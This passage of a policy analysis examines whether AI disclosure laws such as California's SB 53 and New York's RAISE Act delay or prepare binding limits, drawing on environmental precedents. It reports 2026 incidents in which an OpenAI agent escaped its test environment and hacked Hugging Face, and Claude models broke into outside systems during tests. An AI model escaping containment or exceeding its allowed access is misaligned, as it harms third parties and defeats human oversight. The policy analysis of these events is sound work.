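Part of the reported fall in releases was not real. A factory could reclassify waste as material recovered during production and stop reporting it. One study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 attributed half of the reductions to such changes. If the same share applied to the whole 46% fall in releases, the real fall would be 23%. Factories could also drop out of the data by using slightly less of a chemical than the reporting threshold. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.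 The two estimates can't be added together because they cover different places and periods and may partly overlap.

Other rules account for some of the real reductions. The 1990 amendments pushed air releases down, so a later fall in the figures is partly due to the limit that earlier figures had helped to pass. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, found strong evidence that they became cleaner largely as a by-product of conventional limits on other pollutants. Its best guess was that disclosure itself contributed because state and local governments used the reports to put pressure on companies. It found no significant drop in oil companies' share prices when the figures came out.

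The 46% figure accurately describes the reports, but it is a poor estimate of what disclosure achieved. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that the inventory contains only factories that had to report, so it can't show what they would have released without that requirement. Tomar's study of greenhouse gas reporting could at least use Canadian factories for comparison.

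The reports also measured releases in pounds, so a company could improve its ranking by cutting a large release of a mild chemical and leaving a small release of a dangerous one alone. Executives who wanted to get off the list of top polluters by the following year chose quick changes over redesigning their processes. AI developers might respond the same way to any simple public score for safety.

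### Acid rain research

The 1990 amendments also capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The cap and the air toxics standards are parts of the same statute, so they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

In 1980 Congress set up the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to study the causes and effects of acid rain. The program did not require companies to disclose anything, but the argument for it was the one people now make for AI reporting, that the government should gather evidence before it imposes a limit.

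The timing seems to count against that argument. Around the time the program began, the US and Canadian governments said in a memorandum, quoted by the National Academies, that they were "convinced" the best protection was to reduce pollution. The Reagan administration then opposed new controls and called for more study. The cap passed a decade after the program began, as the research ended. The delay fits the substitution claim, since the research gave opponents a respectable reason to wait.

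But opponents had other reasons to resist a cap, since coal-mining states feared for jobs and utilities did not want to pay for cleaner fuel or equipment. The deadlock ended after George H. W. Bush, who supported a cap, became president in 1989. Congress would probably have struggled to pass one under Reagan even without a research program, so the program may have delayed a cap by a few years or not at all.

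Accounts also differ on whether the research informed the cap. In the abstract of *NAPAP*, the economist Milton Russell says the program produced an unprecedented body of science but had "virtually nil" influence on the law. He blames the program for failing to assess what its findings meant and for communicating them too late, and political forces for wanting a law more than a full account of the issues. EPA, whose scientists did much of the research, says the work supported policies such as the cap. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* goes further and presents the 1990 amendments as the program's legacy.

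These accounts may describe different stages of the work. EPA says the program greatly improved scientists' understanding of acid rain "in just a few years". If so, its early findings could have helped persuade people that the problem was real, while the assessments Russell had in mind came too late to shape the law. The later research would then have added little to the case for a cap. The comparison is discouraging for anyone planning a long study, because the half-billion-dollar program had less obvious influence on the 1990 statute than a single total from companies' Toxics Release Inventory forms.

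Congress continued the research after it passed the cap, and told the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to report on the cap's costs, benefits and effectiveness, as the program explains in a later report. According to The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, the cap far exceeded its goals for reducing emissions at a fraction of the predicted cost. Earlier research could not have established this as well, because much of the saving depended on how companies responded once they had to cut emissions.

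### California's AB 32

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006, known as AB 32, included both a reporting requirement and a limit on emissions from the start. It ordered the state's Air Resources Board to make large emitters report their emissions and to bring statewide emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020. The law allowed the board to set up a market in emission permits to meet that target, and the board did so. Companies filed their first mandatory reports in 2009, and the market's cap took effect in 2013.

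The legislature chose the limit before the board had officially calculated the 1990 level. The board settled on about 427 million tonnes in December 2007, more than a year after the governor signed the law. Legislators could commit themselves without precise data, as long as they had a date and a quantity that officials could later measure.

Earlier voluntary reporting had helped a little. California had a registry in which companies could record their emissions, and AB 32 required the board to use the registry's methods where feasible. But the mandatory reports weren't needed to win support for a limit. The board used each company's emissions data to run the market and check compliance. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether reports create support for limits. It does show that a legislature can require both at once, and that the reports are then much harder to dismiss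 as useless, as EPA came to dismiss the GHGRP.

An AI law modeled on AB 32 would order an agency to set a standard for releasing AI systems by a fixed date, and would give the agency developers' test results to base it on. Setting that standard would be harder than setting AB 32's emissions limit, because AI risk has no agreed unit like the tonne of emissions.

### What separates the cases

Disclosure laws did the most visible damage when they barred other rules, but such bars can't explain every delay. The 1906 drug law had no comparable bar, and Congress still took 32 years to require safety review.

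Disasters did not always lead to limits either. The 1937 poisoning and thalidomide both produced stricter drug laws, while Bhopal led Congress to require emergency plans and reports. Most of thalidomide's victims were abroad, as Bhopal's were, so distance doesn't explain the difference. A better explanation is that a stronger drug bill was already before Congress in 1937 and 1962, with an agency or a senator pressing for it, while no bill to limit routine toxic releases was close to passing in 1986. By 1990 one was, and the reports helped it pass.

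The agencies that received the information also had enforcement powers. The FDA could seize goods under the weak 1906 act, and officials learned from each seizure where the law failed. By October 1990, EPA had filed more than 200 civil complaints against companies that did not report to the inventory. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, concludes from a wider set of environmental programs that disclosure seldom changes behaviour through persuasion or markets, and works best when a legal mechanism makes use of the information. California's Office of Emergency Services has little enforcement power under SB 53.

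Fixed dates mattered in two of the cases. Congress had to reconsider cigarette advertising in 1969 because its temporary bar on FTC action was about to expire, and AB 32 gave the Air Resources Board deadlines for the reports and the limit. According to the CDC, the 1965 cigarette law also required the FTC to report every year and recommend legislation, much as SB 53 requires annual recommendations. Congress could ignore a recommendation, but the FTC could act without Congress once the bar expired. SB 53 sets no date after which a limit takes effect or an agency may impose one.

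## Whether a stricter AI law was available in 2024 and 2025

The GHGRP was a weak test of the substitution claim because Congress probably never had the votes for a cap on emissions. AI legislation is a better test because the California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban.

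### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Wiener's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

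The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The Attorney General could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

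In late August 2024, California's legislature passed an AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, as Matt Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He did not reject regulation in general, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted.

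Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This is Edelman's argument about symbolic reassurance, used against a limit. It applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also selects models by computing power. He could reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, but that would mean his main objection was to the duties.

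California had no transparency law for frontier models in 2024, so such a law could not have displaced SB 1047. The prospect of milder measures may still have made the veto easier. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and he convened the expert group that month. But his stated objections were to SB 1047 itself, and there is no sign that he would have signed it without these alternatives.

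### What SB 53 lost before it passed

Wiener did not bring the ban back in 2025. SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it in that form 37–0. The bill gained its reporting duties in July, after the expert group published its report. That month an Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits and approved the bill 9–0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Even this version set no outside standard. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

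On September 5, eight days before the legislature's final vote, the Assembly removed the audits from SB 53 and weakened its penalties, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The changes were large enough that the Assembly's privacy committee had to hear the bill again. CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that Bauer-Kahan limited each side to two witnesses with two minutes each. The committee approved the bill 12–1, the Assembly passed it 59–7, and the Senate agreed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

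The version of the bill with audits had left committee with no votes against it, so the cuts were probably meant to satisfy developers and a governor who had already vetoed one bill. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

The September cuts removed audits from SB 53 and made it a worse disclosure law, but they did not remove any limit on what developers may release. Losing the audits weakens the claim that the law prepares the way for binding limits, because audits would have given later legislators more reason to trust developers' reports. A release ban probably could not have become law in California in 2025. Newsom did not change his position until 2026, so he would have had the same reasons to veto a ban as he had to veto SB 1047 in 2024.

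### How New York's ban disappeared

New York is the harder case for defenders of SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, sent another that December, and kept revising the bill until June 2025. The version he introduced required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the legislature passed the bill without either provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes on June 12, 2025 as 58–1 and 119–22. SB 53 had no reporting duties then, so nobody could yet have offered it as an alternative.

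On December 9, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul sent the legislature a proposal that replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's wording, almost verbatim. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature promises to pass a second bill changing it. MultiState says Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused. A source quoted in Lapowsky's article *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

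The sponsors won back a few provisions, and Hochul signed on December 19. She signed the second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
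|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to put appropriate safeguards in place | Yes | Only what the developer's framework promises | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
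| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if training cost over $5 million | Not specifically covered | Not specifically covered |
| Reportable incidents | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already done harm | Mostly events that have already done harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
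| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | No | No |

The amended law and SB 53 list the same ten matters that a framework must address and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. New York also copied California's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it tightened the wording in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also require further reporting and publication. The provision granting that power does not mention limits on release, so the office probably could not bring back the ban by regulation.

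The June text would have required a company whose model weights were stolen to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text requires it to report the theft only if someone dies or is hurt. The revenue test also exempts a laboratory from the framework duty if it trains a frontier model before it has much income. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a company that the original test would probably have caught.

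The amendments also delayed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, to January 2027. Under the original schedule, the law would have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI would arguably have had to report the break-in to New York, because the original June text covered a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

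The amended law is stricter in a few respects. It covers catastrophes that threaten more than 50 people, while the June text required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also requires a public report on each new model, and confidential summaries of any assessment a large developer makes of the risks from internal use of its models.

### What the participants said about why

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Her complaint has some merit, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, judged California's law more prescriptive about what a safety plan must contain. But Hochul could have asked for a definition of unreasonable risk instead of removing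 the ban, and vagueness doesn't explain why she wanted to cut the penalty for a first violation by 90%.

She gave a different reason in her announcement, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), where she praised the law for "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Lobbyists had also argued that state laws should match. This argument depended on there being another state law to match, SB 53. Salib had pointed out in June that the first state law on catastrophic AI risk could not create a patchwork, because there was nothing for it to conflict with.

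Gounardes blamed pressure from "Big Tech and VC bullies", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. That week Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the ads had scared Hochul. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her.

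Hochul received money from both sides, since Bores had held a fundraiser for her that brought in $250,000. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

The sponsors called the deal a victory. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A month earlier, when the bill still contained the ban, he had told Tech Brew that he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were the only standard in five or ten years.

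SB 53 mattered because it was a finished text that developers already had to follow. Once Hochul proposed it, the two sides bargained over what to add to it instead of starting from the sponsors' own bill. The usual explanations of how reporting displaces limits don't fit these events very well, because neither Hochul nor the lobbyists seem to have argued that California had dealt with the danger or that New York should wait for California's reports.

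### Whether Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the bill

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that without it New York might have got no law. Their best evidence is an October 2025 report in Transformer, in which insiders thought an outright veto of New York's RAISE Act unlikely, "especially following the passage of SB 53", but feared that industry pressure would weaken the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts in the state worth more than $250,000 that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills.

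Newsom's veto also supports the reply. When he received a similar ban, no state had a transparency law to copy, and he rejected the whole bill. The comparison is imperfect because SB 1047 demanded more than the RAISE Act and most of the companies it covered were in his state. Hochul had also shown she would veto a prominent bill after months of delay, as she did in 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements.

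On the other hand, the legislature's votes in June were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because legislators who vote for a bill often will not defy a governor of their own party over it. Public opinion probably made a veto less attractive, as 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill in one poll.

It seems most likely that Hochul would have weakened the bill anyway, using some other text. Berman and Oberfield describe chapter amendments as a tool she has used actively, and the RAISE Act had already lost its audits before SB 53 contained any reporting duties. It is much less clear whether a narrower ban would have survived those negotiations.

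Even a small chance that the ban would have survived without SB 53 could matter. Suppose that without SB 53 New York's bill had a 30% chance of being vetoed, and that any law without a ban prevents 10% of the expected harm. If a law with the ban would have prevented 60%, SB 53 left New York worse off as long as the ban had more than a 6% chance of surviving. If it would have prevented only 20%, which may be more realistic for a rule that relies on developers' own tests, the chance would have to be more than 30%. These figures are made up, and they leave out any good SB 53 does elsewhere and any effect on later laws.

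Documents from the summer of 2025 could narrow the range. A draft veto message or a list of amendments that Hochul's staff prepared before September 29 would show what she intended when there was no California law to copy. Companies' letters to her office would also help. In October, Transformer reported that the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress had called for a veto. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that by December, AI companies and start-ups were suggesting that the bill mirror SB 53. If some of the same companies had first asked for a veto and then for a bill like SB 53, SB 53 probably made a veto less likely and the loss of the ban more likely.

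## What followed the state transparency laws

New York used SB 53 as a ready-made replacement for a release ban. Over the following year, lawmakers also used it as a base for stricter rules. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that requires audits. In December, California legislators introduced bills that would put state-assigned evaluators inside AI companies and cap the computing power used to build better models. None of the December bills is law. Between July and December, AI models under test broke into real companies' systems, so it is hard to tell how much SB 53 contributed to the move toward stricter rules.

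### From Illinois to the December bills

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but cut them from SB 53. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say SB 53 inspired the Illinois framework. Illinois therefore drew on California's law and restored part of what California had removed.

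Illinois legislators almost certainly voted before the Hugging Face attack became public on July 21. California was also working on outside checks by then. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described proposed standards for third-party assessments of AI systems in June. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Lawmakers took these steps without a disaster to prompt them, but the steps concerned verification. An auditor can find that a company broke its own promises, but can't hold it to anything stricter unless the law sets another standard.

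The summer's incidents changed what politicians were willing to propose. On July 21, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and UK government testers reported a separate incident (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*).

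On September 18, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him on at least four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside every large developer's laboratories
- having outsiders verify the frameworks and reports that companies must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
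- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent break-ins

The kill switch had been part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). Newsom's order put no new duty on any developer.

In late October, legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing, which Leathley (2026) covered in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

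Newsom published the agency's report two days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report went well beyond his four questions. It recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, or AI designing its own successor.

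The report left some difficult choices to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised it but noted that it did not settle who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collects favourable reactions and so gives little indication of how much opposition the proposals will face.

### What AB 1 and SB 27 would change

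Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, the first day of the new legislative session. The bill would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Her committee had added audits to SB 53, but they were later removed. The table compares the two bills, drawing on Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and, for the computing threshold, Mowshowitz.

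| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable, for incidents like those of summer 2026 |
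| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | As the developer's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services could issue them |

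The spending test would close SB 53's gap for laboratories with little revenue.

The company in the earlier example finds three weeks before launch that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under AB 1, it would have had to assess that risk before its own staff used the model, and a state-assigned evaluator would probably know the result. It is less clear that the state could stop the launch. Bauer-Kahan says the state could use the emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident. An alarming test result may not count as one. Her summary doesn't mention a general ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act. But Mowshowitz says AB 1 and SB 27 implement the November report's recommendations, which include minimum state standards, so a standard could determine whether the company may launch.

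SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more aggressive. It would make large developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that goes into AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. Mowshowitz adds that it could lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance. The Office of Emergency Services could also limit the deployment of frontier models, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

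If a law caps only the share of computing power a developer can use to build more capable models, the amount used can still grow as the developer's total grows. Suppose a developer has 100 units and uses 60 to build more capable models. A 40% cap would cut that to 40. If the developer then doubled its total to 200 units, the cap would allow 80, more than it used before the law.

The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If total computing power doubled over a year, the office would have to lower the cap from 40% to about 34%, 28%, 24% and finally 20% to hold research at 40 units. A developer could also relabel ordinary research as risk mitigation, much as factories reclassified waste to improve their figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, and the independent evaluators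 would have to catch this.

Still, unlike SB 53, SB 27 deals with a quantity that every company can report in roughly the same units. Like California's AB 32 on greenhouse gases, it would introduce the reports and the limit in one law, so legislators would not have to wait for the reports to justify the limit.

Two other bills came with them. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, which would be temporary and apply to self-improving AI, judging by KTVU's description of the package in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz believes SB 13 builds on AB 1. The legislature begins work in earnest on January 4, 2027, and any of these bills could change a great deal or fail.

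AB 1 has unusually strong backing for a new bill. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, and Attorney General Bonta's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". Their support is evidence that SB 53 did not end the debate over AI regulation in California.

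### How the incidents came to light

The break-ins are the most obvious cause of the change, and they would have happened even without SB 53. The law doesn't specify how developers should secure a test environment.

SB 53 could have affected whether the public heard about the attacks, though. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the law's threshold for reporting to the government, and that much of what is known comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. The UK testers did not need a California law to report what they found. Hugging Face, as the victim of a hack, could also have gone public if OpenAI had kept quiet.

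SB 53 may have helped in less visible ways. Its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gave companies another reason to be candid once they decided to speak. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services on its recommendations. Staff who had read companies' confidential risk summaries may therefore have influenced the November report, though there is no public evidence that they did.

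Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the state had trouble getting information even after it began to investigate. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as CyberScoop's Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled yet. If Bonta is right, the state still lacked a full account of the incidents it most wanted to understand after a year of SB 53.

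The lawsuit does not appear to depend on SB 53 either. Boone describes claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta could have brought these claims under older law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he began investigating after the Hugging Face attack. His office says it is also monitoring compliance with SB 53. That monitoring could produce evidence for later rules.

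SB 53's public failure did contribute to the case for stricter rules. Bauer-Kahan cites the gap in its reporting duty as a reason for AB 1, and Newsom asked how to close it. The Food and Drug Administration similarly used the weaknesses of the 1906 drug law in the 1930s. But if California had passed no law in 2025, legislators in 2026 could have argued more simply that companies had no duty to report anything. The defective duty probably did not make a better case for strict rules than the absence of one would have.

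### Warnings and the election

By September people inside the industry were asking for limits. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Several industry leaders then endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. Newsom's order followed within about a week, according to Kuang. Newsom wrote in the order that company leaders were among those who wanted the industry to pace development and who invited stricter regulation.

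These warnings also didn't depend on SB 53. Its whistleblower protections cover reports to superiors and officials, not public resignations, and Amodei needed no legal protection to call for a slowdown.

The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the attacks, because each made the other more persuasive. Prominent researchers had warned about extinction for years, but no governor had proposed a cap on AI research in response. The attacks gave the public something concrete to connect with those warnings, and support from company leaders weakened the usual objection that strict rules would wreck the industry.

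The election matters more for what happens next than for how the change began. Newsom issued his order more than six weeks before the November vote, and the agency's report was due by a deadline he had already set. Politicians can act in anticipation of an election, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

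Becerra's victory affects whether AB 1 can become law, because he will be the one to sign or veto it. SB 53 had no apparent effect on the election result, though Becerra cited it in his promise, saying that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest. A politician can easily defend strengthening an existing law, and without one Becerra would have had to describe the same programme differently.

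### What SB 53's text and agencies added

Of the developments described here, AB 1 depends most on SB 53. It amends SB 53's definitions, incident rules and whistleblower protections, and adds the evaluators and emergency powers. Newsom's question about verifying companies' frameworks made sense only because SB 53 already required them. The Office of Emergency Services also already had a role in AI safety that a new law could expand.

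Legislators introduced the bills only 19 days after the November report was published. The drafters had surely started earlier, but having an existing statute to amend probably saved them time. It may also have settled arguments about wording that would otherwise have slowed AB 1.

The California legislature had already passed SB 1047, however, so even without SB 53, Bauer-Kahan or a colleague could have revived that bill after the Hugging Face attack. It would have been a more dated starting point than SB 53, but a stricter one.

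SB 27 builds less on SB 53, because its main tool is a limit on how companies use computing power, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish a breakdown of that use. The bill would still rely on the Office of Emergency Services, but setting caps on research would require very different skills from receiving incident reports.

A comparison with Congress also suggests that the incidents mattered more than the earlier law. Congress had passed no transparency law for frontier AI, yet by early December its members had put forward three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because members of Congress could borrow ideas from the states. States without a transparency law will provide a better comparison in 2027. If they respond to the incidents with bills as strict as California's,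 SB 53 was probably not necessary for the change.

Most plausibly, the incidents and warnings led politicians to consider limits on development, while SB 53 affected the form of AB 1 and perhaps its speed. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier SB 27 would have been well outside what politicians took seriously, and he attributes the change to "events". Illinois and California, however, were already acting on the demand for outside audits before the attacks became public. SB 53 deserves more credit there, although Bauer-Kahan and others had wanted audits before SB 53 passed.

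### How each side reads the record

People who defended SB 53 as a first step can point out that legislators introduced a much stronger version 14 months after Newsom signed it. The substitution claim would have predicted that legislators would wait for the first summary of incidents, but they did not. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, are sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, so working on disclosure did not stop them from campaigning for limits. Newsom now supports ideas he rejected in 2024.

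SB 813, the law on independent verifiers, provides a smaller test. Leicht had worried that relying on private verifiers would let lawmakers grow complacent. Newsom signed the bill in early September, asked about stricter requirements later that month, and was promoting standards set by the state by November. The new law did not stop him from seeking more, though the attacks may have prevented complacency that would otherwise have set in.

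Critics see the same dates differently. Politicians proposed limits only after models had attacked real companies, and SB 53 had been law for almost ten months when OpenAI announced the first of those attacks. A bill introduced in December often reaches California's governor the following September, so without special urgency AB 1 would become law about two years after SB 53. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. For someone who agrees, a law in late 2027 may be too late, even if SB 53 made it more likely to pass.

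SB 53 did not cause all of the delay, because Newsom probably would not have signed a release ban in 2025. Frontier disclosure was also only part of the legislature's work on AI in 2026. Tobey and colleagues list bills on employers, advertisers, healthcare providers, chatbots and lawyers, among others. One would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire someone. If other AI work took time away from limits on frontier models that year, most of that work was on subjects other than frontier disclosure.

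A release ban also probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during testing, which the bans in SB 1047 and New York's original bill largely exempted. SB 1047's separate requirements for security, audits and a working shutdown mechanism would have been more relevant, but nobody can say whether they would have kept OpenAI's agent inside its test environment.

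The new proposals focus more on what happens before release. AB 1 would require an assessment before a company uses a model internally, the November report recommends independent checks during training, and SB 27 concerns research itself. This supports the idea that later limits can be better, because laws written in 2024 and 2025 focused on release and would have missed part of the danger. But lawmakers seem to have learned about that danger mainly from the attacks and from what companies chose to publish about them.

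In 2027, California's legislature will again consider a milder measure and a stricter one at the same time. Becerra's promise closely matches AB 1 but does not mention a cap on self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly urged Becerra to prioritize SB 27 as well. If legislators pass AB 1 and then say its evaluators should have a few years to report before the state considers a cap, critics could make the same argument about AB 1 that they made about SB 53.

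## How a disclosure law can block or prompt later rules

California could enact AB 1 and a cap on AI research in 2027 and still be unable to enforce either. Federal law takes priority over state law, so Congress could pass a transparency law with a single clause that cancels stricter state rules, whatever voters and legislators thought of them.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption means a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law, or stops the lower government from making one. SB 53 does this on a small scale by barring California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress can do the same to the states.

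A federal disclosure law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. A ceiling can also block state rules on matters the federal law doesn't regulate. For example, a federal law might require only reports but override every state law on frontier AI, including release bans, which would leave developers with no state or federal limits.

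Courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress has said nothing about state laws. A federal law meant as a minimum standard is therefore less likely to block stricter state laws if it says that states may pass them.

### A stricter state bill under two federal proposals

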